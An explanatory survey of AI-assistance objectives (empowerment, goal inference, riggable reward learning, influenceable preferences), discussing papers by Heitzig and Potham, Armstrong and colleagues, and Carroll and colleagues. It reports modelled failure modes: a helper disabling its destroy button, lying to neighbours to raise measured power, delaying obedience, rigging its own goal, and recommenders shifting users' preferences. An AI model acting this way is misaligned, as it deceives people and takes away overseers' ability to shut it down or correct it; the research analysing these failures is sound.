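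C_g(s) = 1 if s fulfills g, and otherwise γ_H · E[C_g(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ_H, which is below 1, makes goals count for less the longer they take. C_g is zero if the game ends without the goal. The expectation uses a model of how the person behaves when pursuing g, including her mistakes, together with the helper's own actual policy. Her power is then

Power(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

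If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favor, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives her log₂(4 · ¼) = 0 bits. The full objective also combines power across people, with extra protection for those who have the least.

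This measure removes the reward for indecision, because the helper considers every goal the person might have, and her score is the same whether or not she has chosen one. It also removes the reward for permanent blocking, because C_g takes the helper's policy into account. In the hall, she has nine possible goals, which are entering one of the eight rooms or staying put. If the helper opens whichever door she tries, her power is about log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits. If it will block every door, she can only stay put, and her power is zero.

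**Menu size.** A helper that maximizes empowerment should offer as many options as it can. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks among k options and is Boltzmann-rational, so that she usually picks the one she wants but makes more mistakes as the list grows. If β measures how reliably she chooses, the best number of options is

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the ideal menu has about six options. From a menu of six, she gets what she wants 60% of the time, and her power is 1.1 bits. From a menu of 100, she gets it 7% of the time, and her power is −1.1 bits, although her empowerment in the original sense would be 6.6 bits. The ideal menu size depends heavily on ζ and grows without limit as ζ approaches 1.

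**Asking for confirmation.** Next, suppose a person orders the helper to do A or B but gives the wrong order, or the wrong answer to a request for confirmation, with probability ε. The helper acts only after she has given the same order k times in a row, and otherwise starts again. For each goal,

C = γ_Hᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γ_Hᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With γ_H = 0.99 and a human who makes mistakes 10% of the time (ε = 10%), C is 0.891 if the helper obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. A helper maximizing C therefore asks once and then obeys. If the human makes mistakes only 1% of the time, obeying at once is slightly better. A helper maximizing ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for the human's mistakes.

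*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives this apparent remedy for resistance to commitment for a helper that has promised in advance to obey after k orders and whose objective counts her power only at the moment of the promise. A helper whose objective also counts her later power still has a reason to delay. Suppose that, in the hall, it can promise to open any door she picks after a fixed wait. With ζ = 2 and γ_H = 0.99, a wait of one step gives her 3.1 bits for that step and nothing once she is in a room. A wait of 100 steps gives her only 1.05 bits at first, but her power stays at least that high for all 100 steps, so the total is over 100 bits. Heitzig and Potham's method of adding up power over time, which penalizes moments of low power, also favors the longer wait if the helper is patient. They note that delaying an irreversible action leaves the person with the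 power to decide for longer. They expect the helper to obey eventually, since otherwise she could not attain the goal at all, but in the hall it may not obey until the last step.

The measure also rewards a helper for making binding commitments. If a button reliably summons the robot to the kitchen, a person can plan around it, whatever she wants to do there. Heitzig and Potham prove this for a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the helper might do anything it has not ruled out. If the helper promises to follow the policy it would have followed anyway, its behavior stays the same, but the person's beliefs about it become correct. Her plans for every possible goal are then at least as good as before, and usually better, so promising never lowers the helper's score.

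In the 2025 version, the person expects the worst action the helper has not ruled out, so each promise makes her more confident. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. The 2026 proof needs a weaker assumption, but a promise helps her only if she understands it, and a real policy may be far too complicated to explain to anyone.

### What the new measure still gets wrong

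Heitzig and Potham concede that their helper would probably stop people from destroying it. In their 2026 model, a person has y bits of power with the helper running and x bits without it. A working pause button gives her one more bit, and a working destroy button gives her another. But the helper expects her to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q. She loses y − x bits temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. For most values of these variables, the helper disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. With y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, they find that it allows pausing as long as p is below about 1 in 11.

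That figure is probably too optimistic. The proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, while the paper's formula for long-term power puts the bits in the exponent of 2. With that formula and both of its inequality parameters set to 1, a loss of ten bits makes a paused step about a thousand times as bad for the helper's objective as an active one. The helper then allows pausing only if p is below about 1 in 1,000, whereas with a loss of one bit it would always allow pausing. So the more a person relies on the helper, the less readily it allows itself to be switched off, even briefly. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such dependence by making the helper plan for its own breakdown.

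Heitzig and Potham also concede that the helper might mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbors share a broken ramp, and each will repair one half only if they expect the other to do the same. Neither expects it, so the ramp stays broken. A helper could falsely tell each that the other has already agreed. Both then do the work, they can reach more places, and their measured power rises. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the helper itself predicts. The penalty might discourage lies that stay false, but it would miss this one, because both beliefs come true as soon as the neighbors act on them.

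Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power as the objective measures it. But that defense holds only if the measure captures everything that matters about power, and they expect it to miss some subtle but important aspects. All these results come from small models solved by hand or numerically, and the 2026 paper leaves tests of the full method to later work.

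## Goal inference: mistaken goals and goals steered toward easy ones

An empowerment helper may keep a person in the hall with eight doors because its score does not depend on which door she wants. A helper that knew her goal could open the right door and step aside. The usual way to find that goal is inverse planning, which infers it from her actions. A helper that uses this method can infer the wrong goal even if it does nothing to influence her. Under some scoring rules, it can also score higher by pushing her toward a different goal.

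### From a few steps to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed the method as a model of how people understand one another. An observer works out how a roughly rational person would act for each possible goal, then applies Bayes' rule to what she actually did:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the actions, and ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. For P(actions | goal), Baker and colleagues assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, and β again sets how reliable she is.

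Suppose the woman relearning to walk comes out of her bedroom into a straight hall. The kitchen is three steps to the left and the bathroom three steps to the right, and at this hour she goes to the kitchen 30% of the time. Each step costs her 1. If she wants the kitchen, a step to the right adds two steps to her trip, so with β = 1 she steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If she wants the bathroom, she steps left with probability 0.12. When she does step left, the helper compares:

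Kitchen: 0.88 · 0.3 = 0.264

Bathroom: 0.12 · 0.7 = 0.084

The kitchen now has a probability of 0.264/0.348, or 76%. A second step left raises it to 96%. If β were 2, one step would have raised it to 96%. If β were 0, the helper would learn nothing from any number of steps.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. The model that best matched their answers allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. In the hall, suppose the woman has a one-in-four chance after each step of dropping her goal and picking again. If she takes two steps left and then one right, a helper that accounts for this estimates a 32% chance that she is heading for the kitchen. A helper that assumes she never changes her goal estimates 76%.

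### From inference to help

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, built a definition of helping on top of this:

helper's reward = ρ · E[the other's reward] − cost of the helper's action

The helper bases this expectation on its model of what the other agent is trying to do. The weight ρ sets how much the helper "cares" about the other agent relative to its own effort, and a negative ρ makes the helper hinder the other agent. If pushing a boulder aside lowers the helper's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's expected reward by 0.4, a helper with ρ = 5 pushes it and a helper with ρ = 1 does not.

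Twenty adults watched a large dot interact with a small one and judged whether the large dot was helping, hindering or pursuing an object of its own. The model's probabilities correlated with their judgments at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. For a rival model based on visual cues, such as the distance between the dots, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66. So the formula describes fairly well what people recognize as help in simple scenes. Ullman and colleagues point out that people often help with goals they think will probably fail, which the formula doesn't capture.

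The small dot in these scenes pays no attention to what the large dot wants, but a real person knows she has a helper and can act to inform it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as what researchers now call an *assistance game*, in which the helper and the person share one reward function that only the person knows. The game starts with a random draw of a value θ, which represents what she wants. She sees θ, while the helper knows only how likely each value is. At every step, they both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

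In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she does the same here, a robot that takes this as her usual best choice infers only that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumes people act as if nobody were watching would misread her choice.

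### Wrong goals without any influence

Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose the woman in the hall is going to the garden door, which lies beyond the kitchen, but the helper considers only the kitchen and the bathroom. After she takes three steps left, it gives the kitchen a probability of 99.4%. Once she passes the kitchen, each step takes her away from both rooms and is equally unlikely under both goals, so the probability stays at 99.4%. Du and colleagues' goal-inference helper made the same kind of mistake when it put a block on a goal missing from its list. The probabilities only compare the listed goals with one another, so a helper has to check separately whether any of them fits.

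In *shared control*, a person steers a robot arm and the robot adds its own movements toward the goal it infers. Designers usually list the candidate goals in advance. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) used five objects on a table for a reaching task. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two small boxes eight centimeters apart. Such lists work in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what the person will reach for, but a kitchen has far more possible goals.

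*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the list of possible goals and revise it during the task. In many parallel calls, the model reads a description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected, then proposes goals such as "open the oven". The system merges proposals that mean the same thing. It stops collecting them when the share that has appeared only once falls to 5% (two out of 40, for instance), and drops those rare ones. It then updates each goal's probability by comparing the direction of the joystick with the direction that goal requires. The robot helps only when its confidence in a goal is above 80%, and its commands then make up just 10% of the movement. If the person steers more than 90 degrees away from the direction of every candidate goal, she gets full control back. In the hall, that check would catch the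 mistake about the garden door, but only after the woman had passed the kitchen.

Twelve people used the system for tabletop tasks, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives. On tasks for which it had no prepared skills, users had to steer the whole way the first time, but by the third time they succeeded in every trial. A rival system succeeded about 67% of the time even though users told it their goal aloud. Success and total time were about the same as with plain joystick control, but users spent less time steering. However, the 5% rule estimates how often the language model would generate something new, which is a poor guide to how often the person will think of something new. If she wants to use the oven as a bread box and the model never generates that idea, the list looks complete without it.

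A robot can also make its guess visible so that the person can correct it. Liu and colleagues had the robot exaggerate its movement toward the inferred object. In a computer game with two neighboring targets, players could tell which one the robot had inferred in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance and 96% with moderate exaggeration. With a real robot arm, people steered 27% less, though the task took 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confident in a wrong guess, and they warn that its assertive movements might then make the mistake harder to override.

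**People who are still learning.** A helper can consider the right goal and still fail to identify it if it misjudges how the person acts on that goal. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a walker learning its way around a slippery grid and an observer trying to infer which of 25 reward functions the walker had. The observer initially gave each function a 4% probability and assumed the walker was already practiced. After 181 walks, it gave the true function barely more than 4%. Observers that expected the walker to learn did much better, often even when they had the details of its learning wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated helpers for people who are learning by trial which of several options is best. Most did better with a helper that modeled their learning, but a helper that ignored it could leave them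 worse off than having no helper.

**Goals and irrationality.** A more basic problem is that even watching someone forever would not tell the helper what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behavior into two hidden parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. The helper sees only the result, p(R). If the woman goes to the kitchen every morning, at least three pairs of planner and reward function predict her every step equally well: she wants to be there and plans well, she wants to stay away and plans as badly as possible, or she wants nothing and simply behaves this way.

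Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Turning "wants it and plans well" into "hates it and plans terribly" adds only two minus signs to the program. The explanation without any goal is simpler still because it needs little more than a record of the behavior, while a realistic explanation has to specify both her wishes and her biases. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is shortest.

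People nevertheless read each other's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by the *normative assumptions* people share about what counts as a mistake. A helper's designer has to add such assumptions too, such as Baker and colleagues' assumption that people are roughly rational. The result means that a wrong assumption can go unnoticed, not that goal inference fails in practice. If the woman often stays in bed, she may enjoy resting, or she may want to get up but overestimate the risk of falling. Both explanations can predict her behavior equally well, but a helper would bring her breakfast if it believed the first and offer her an arm to help her up if it believed the second.

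### Easy to infer, easy to satisfy, easy to predict

Critics of goal inference sometimes worry that a helper will prefer people with "easy" goals. "Easy" has three meanings here, and each would push the helper toward different behavior.

| Meaning | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to infer | How little doubt about the goal remains after the helper has seen a few actions | She asks for help to walk unaided by summer |
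| Easy to satisfy | How much of the possible reward the helper can obtain | She wants some music on |
| Easy to predict | How little doubt there is about her next action | She does the same things at the same hours every day |

A helper can learn from one sentence that a person wants to walk unaided by summer, but that goal may be impossible to achieve. Her request for music is easy to meet, but it doesn't tell the helper which station she will choose tomorrow. The sharpest difference is between inferring what she wants and predicting what she will do. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict everything a person does and still not know what she wants.

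### Why a fixed goal gives no reason to steer

In an assistance game, the helper's expected score is

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · V_θ(π)

V_θ(π) is the expected total reward under goal θ if the helper follows policy π. The policy affects what happens but not P(θ), because θ is drawn at random before the helper acts.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, where banking is easier to succeed at. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Suppose each goal is equally likely and the wrong career is worth nothing. A helper that learns the child's goal and serves it expects ½ · 10 + ½ · 1 = 5.5. A helper that talks every child into banking expects ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5, because a child whose goal is medicine gets no reward from becoming a banker. The easier goal gives a higher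 reward, but the helper cannot obtain that reward by changing what the child says or does.

The helper cannot gain by slanting its questions either. Suppose it puts the probability of banking at 50% before it asks. An answer may raise that to 90% or lower it to 10%, but if the helper updates correctly, the average over the possible answers is 50% whatever it asks.

When the goal is fixed, the helper has no reason to replace it with an easier one, but it can still influence people in other ways. If someone who wants to become a doctor is about to skip her entrance exam, the helper gains by getting her to take it, and a lie may work as well as an honest reminder.

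Changing goals do not by themselves give the helper a reason to steer them toward easy ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences vary from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so the helper cannot affect it. The paper also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in the adaptive setting, where the sequence is not fixed in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the older setup, in which the human knows the objective and the robot has to learn it.

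The helper has a motive to change a person's goal when it can influence that goal and is scored on the new one. Talking an aspiring doctor into banking then raises the score from 1 to 10, so it is worth doing if the penalty for effort is less than 9. If the helper were still scored on her original goal, the same conversation would lower the score from 1 to 0. The next section takes up the separate problem of which goal should count once she has changed her mind.

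### Scoring by the goal inferred at the end

A helper can also acquire a reason to steer when nobody's goal changes. Armstrong and colleagues study learners that work out their reward function while they act, and whose score depends on the reward function they have settled on by the end:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

Here h is the full history of what the learner did and saw, and P(R | h) is the rule that turns a history into a goal. The policy now affects the score in two ways, by influencing what happens and by influencing which reward function scores it.

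In their example the learner is the child, who asks one parent and adopts the answer as the goal. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother, even though the question no longer teaches the child anything. A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's choices can shift the expected result, as the child's choice does here. A program that asks a user for a password and earns reward for a correct entry has the same problem, because it gains by telling the user the password.

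Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But without that reduction, a banker would get 10 instead of 9, and a doctor would get 1 instead of 0. The child has accepted a sure loss under both goals to choose which one applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabeling of its reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss, while an unriggable process never does.

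Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world, outside the learner's control, determine how likely each goal is to be the right one, and the learner only discovers those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Each μ is a way the world might be. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they agree on, the process is uninfluenceable. The child learns the same fact from either parent.

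An intermediate case looks safe but isn't. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other parent. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in half of the possible worlds the parents disagree, and in those worlds the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask.

A chess example shows how an agent can exploit this gap. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it earns a reward if it wins. Before the flip, it can press a button that changes the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins instead. Pressing the button reverses the agent's goal in every game, but the chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the button because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it wins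 half its games when it tries to win and can lose nearly all of them when it tries to lose, the button almost doubles its score.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, given a rich enough set of possible worlds. This offers limited reassurance because matching those expectations can require assigning strange goals. In the example with two independent parents, the child's goal in the world where both say "banker" would have to be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

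Defining the goal counterfactually can stop an agent from steering it toward an easy one. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is told instead to maximize the function on the note that *would have been* there had nobody switched it on, replacing the note accomplishes nothing. In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the right goal as the one the agent would have learned by following it. The agent can then depart from that policy, but its actions no longer affect the goal.

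Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every move subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each reward function half weight. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer defined the right goal. The table gives the values of the learned policies.

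| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent can already predict the mother's answer, but it walks to her anyway because only the visit makes banking its official goal. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because either parent would make being a doctor its goal, and half of 10 is more than it could earn as a doctor. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

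The comparison favors the remedy by construction, since the mother's answer counts as correct only because the default policy leads to her. If the father's answer were just as good, the ordinary agent's 5.2 in the third row would beat 5.0. The designer therefore has to know in advance which procedure leads to the right goal, and define terms like "asking" and "parent" well enough for a machine. The remedy also conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". A helper that accepts corrections has some reason to influence them, but binding it to a counterfactual may make it ignore a correction that its owner makes for good reasons.

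### Rewarding certainty

A designer who worries about wrong guesses might penalize the helper for being unsure:

R = R_task − c · H(goal | what the helper has seen)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and c is the weight of the penalty. If the helper cannot affect the woman's goals, this mostly rewards it for asking early, though if c is large it may pester her with questions.

But suppose the helper can affect her goals. Each morning she is equally likely to want any of four rooms, so the helper starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Her first three steps reveal nothing because they are the same for every room, so the helper incurs a penalty of 6c. Persuading her to go to the kitchen every morning removes that penalty. If the task reward follows her new goal, persuasion is worthwhile for any positive c. If the task reward still follows what she would have wanted otherwise, and a completed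 trip is worth 1, persuasion sends her to the wrong room three times out of four. It is then worthwhile only if 6c exceeds 0.75, which means c must exceed 1/8. A helper that maximizes effective empowerment has the opposite motive, since it gains from her indecision.

Gopinath and Argall's robot reduces its uncertainty about the user's goal in a harmless way. People with severe motor impairments often control a robot arm through a device that can move it in only one or two directions at a time, so they have to switch modes to move it in other directions. Some modes reveal more about the person's goal than others. If two cups stand side by side, moving the arm left or right shows which one the person wants, but moving it up or down doesn't. When the user presses a button, the robot simulates movement in each direction and selects the mode that would best distinguish between the candidate goals.

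Eight people tried the feature with a joystick and with switches in a headrest. With the headrest, they needed significantly fewer button presses when they used the feature. Completion times did not differ significantly. The success rate was 92.5% with the feature and 97.9% without it, but only 14 of 256 trials failed, so the gap could be chance. The robot changed which commands were available without changing the person's goal. Users decided when to ask for the feature and could switch back at any time.

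Steering people toward goals that are easy to infer has been derived in theory but not yet observed. Gopinath and Argall's study could not have detected it, because the experimenters assigned the goals. The claim that recommendation feeds make users more predictable is about their actions, not their goals, and needs its own evidence. Armstrong and colleagues did observe steering by a simulated agent on a grid of twelve squares, but it steered toward the goal that was easy to satisfy. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent even avoided certainty, because leaving the question open was worth 4.9 to it and asking the father only 0.7.

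## Whose preferences count when the helper can change them

A helper gains by talking an aspiring doctor into banking only if it is scored on her new preferences. This differs from riggable learning, where the helper influences what it learns about a goal, because here the person's preferences really change. She may be sincere both before and after, so somebody has to decide which of her preferences the helper should serve. The problem is already practical. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in people's moral judgments that persisted for 14 days.

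### A model in which preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add one ingredient to the Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world, s, the model tracks the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything that affects how she rates the helper's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the helper's action a can change both the world and the person:

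P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A single event can now have several ratings. For instance, a woman may rate the same quiet evening at home very differently before and after having a child. A designer could treat θ as part of the state, which would turn the model back into an ordinary decision process, but the designer would still have to choose which rating to use as the reward.

The *natural evolution* of her preferences is the way θ would change over time if the helper did nothing. It is a probability distribution over sequences of θ values, since her preferences can also change by chance. A policy *influences* her if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under it influences her.

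This definition is broad enough to include side effects that don't raise the helper's score. Because θ includes beliefs, the definition can also include giving someone information. For example, telling the woman relearning to walk that the kitchen floor is wet changes how she rates a trip there. An influence incentive can therefore be harmless or even welcome.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Without such ambiguity, the helper can follow a policy that is best whichever of those reward functions the person ends up with.

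### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, his original preferences return. The original Bob never wants to see this material and the conspiracy theorist always does, so it is normatively ambiguous what the system should do.

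Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment. Over H steps, the totals are:

Always show: −100 + 100(H − 1)

Do nothing: 10H

After two steps, showing has scored 0 and doing nothing has scored 20. After three, showing has 100 and doing nothing has 30, so influence scores higher from the third step on. If the system discounts later ratings instead of stopping at a fixed step, influence scores higher once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.55, which gives an effective horizon of little more than two steps. This is beneficiary tampering, since the score rises because Bob has changed.

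Most people will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but once energized, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would favor the nudge in this case, though some would say Diana has a right to be left alone.

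A formula that uses only states, probabilities and ratings has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the right answers differ, it must get at least one of them wrong. One could reply that a better way of measuring preferences would give them different ratings. Carroll and colleagues accept that the examples leave out relevant facts, but they doubt that any practical method would capture them all.

### What a longer horizon does

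Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. The theorem concerns a finite world without chance, in which the person has one of two reward functions. The helper can switch her from the old one to the new one by a particular action, and nothing switches her back. Let r_old be the best average reward per step the helper can earn in the long run without ever switching her, and r_new the average it can earn after the switch. At each step, the reward is the rating she gives at the time. If

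r_new > r_old

then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every best policy switches her.

Changing a person's preferences lowers the helper's ratings once, but raises them at every later step. Suppose the helper loses 1,000 points in bad ratings while persuading her, and her new preferences then add 0.1 points per step. The helper recovers the loss after 10,000 steps. A stronger initial objection only lengthens the horizon at which the switch becomes worthwhile. The theorem thus gives a precise condition under which a helper steers people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

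The theorem doesn't cover discounting, which can protect her. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step is worth about 10 in total, far less than the loss of 1,000. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob either, because he can change back, but the arithmetic works the same way.

Shortening the horizon can make things worse, as clickbait shows. Suppose a reader who trusts a site rates an honest headline at 5 and a clickbait headline at 8. After one clickbait story she loses that trust, and the site gets only 1 a day from her from then on. A recommender that looks one day ahead picks clickbait. Over ten days, starting with clickbait yields 8 + 9 = 17, while honest headlines yield 50. The best ten-day plan, nine honest days and then clickbait on the last, yields 53. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

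A longer planning horizon can eliminate one kind of influence and make another possible. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn how to build a habit in users over several weeks. The value of a single kind of influence can also rise and then fall as the horizon grows. In one example that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence becomes possible at a horizon of two steps but is worthwhile for the system only at horizons of six to 15.

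Designers can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Suppose a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session, and its makers repeatedly retrain the predictions on the data it produces. Each round optimizes only the next choice, but it improves the policy for the whole session. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving as if it planned the whole session.

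### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, the designer can try to choose more carefully whose ratings count. Rating everything by the person's original preferences seems to remove any reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues test this idea on the example of Derek, a reluctant poet adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI helper could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every step at −10. That life still scores highest under his original preferences, so a helper that serves those preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It would do the same if he came to rate that life at −10,000. His preferences change as a side effect of the life he originally wanted, and the helper gains nothing from the change.

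The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The columns for Bob and Derek give the best policy when both start with their original preferences.

| Objective | What it maximizes | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The ratings the person gives at each moment | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Rewards a switch to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
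| Final | Her last preferences' rating of every step | Influences him | Influences him | Ignores any objection she no longer holds at the end |
| Initial | Her first preferences' rating of every step | Leaves him alone | Influences him | Can lock her into old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Ratings by the preferences she would have had without the helper | Leaves him alone | Influences him | Gives up on helping her develop beyond that course, and can still change her |
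| Constrained | Real-time ratings, using only policies that don't influence her | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence too, and may leave only inaction |
| Myopic | Her current rating of the next step | Leaves him alone | Influences him | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and plans poorly |
| Privileged | Ratings by one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Requires the designer to know the right preferences, and can still change her |
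| Unambiguously desirable | Benefit to some possible selves, with none worse off than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Inaction is often the only policy that qualifies |

Final reward is the most permissive toward influence. It favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even with a horizon of one step, because Bob rates that step after he has become a theorist. For Derek, the best policy keeps him a poet until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he admires poets again when he looks back on those years.

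Optimizing for initial reward looks safe for Bob only because he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences. If he already is one, the best policy under this objective keeps him one, and pulls him back if he ever loses interest. Measuring again later doesn't necessarily help, since by then he may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. A recommender trained to maximize clicks over time is close to real-time reward. A chatbot trained on people's judgments of finished answers is close to final reward, which would explain why such training can encourage flattery. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, including what counts as one step. If a step is a whole reply rather than a word or word fragment, the chatbot's training looks myopic.

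### When all her selves agree

Maximizing real-time reward can favor influencing a person even if she prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. Suppose she now rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced would rate them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction yields a total reward of 50, while influencing her at every step but the last yields 185.

Carroll and colleagues side with the two selves. A defender of real-time reward could argue that something that raises all her ratings by 20 has made her happier, but that follows only if 20 points mean as much from one self as from the other. The argument also assumes that people report their ratings honestly. If later ratings can outweigh his, the original Bob has a reason to answer −100,000 instead of −100, and the conspiracy theorist has a reason to inflate his own ratings in return.

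The unambiguously desirable objective avoids comparing numbers between selves. A policy π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ she could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ rates it. Among the policies that qualify, the helper picks one that no other improves on for some selves without making it worse for others. Carroll and colleagues' example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst. The helper may therefore push Taylor either way, and the objective leaves open which.

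Cases like Taylor's are probably rare, because a single possible self who objects is enough to block a policy, and a helper that can change people in many ways can produce many possible selves. The objective also needs a clear definition of "inaction", which is missing for a news feed because it always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example and call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

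### Which self has authority

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. Most people believe that any future person must be either them or someone else. If the connection between earlier and later selves instead comes in degrees, Bob may be only loosely connected to the conspiracy theorist he could become, and the theorist's satisfaction is weak compensation for what Bob loses. Parfit later discussed a *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on the aims they have now. Carroll and colleagues consider this roughly equivalent to their initial-reward objective. Parfit also doubted that anyone can judge a life from outside time, since every judgment is made at some moment within it.

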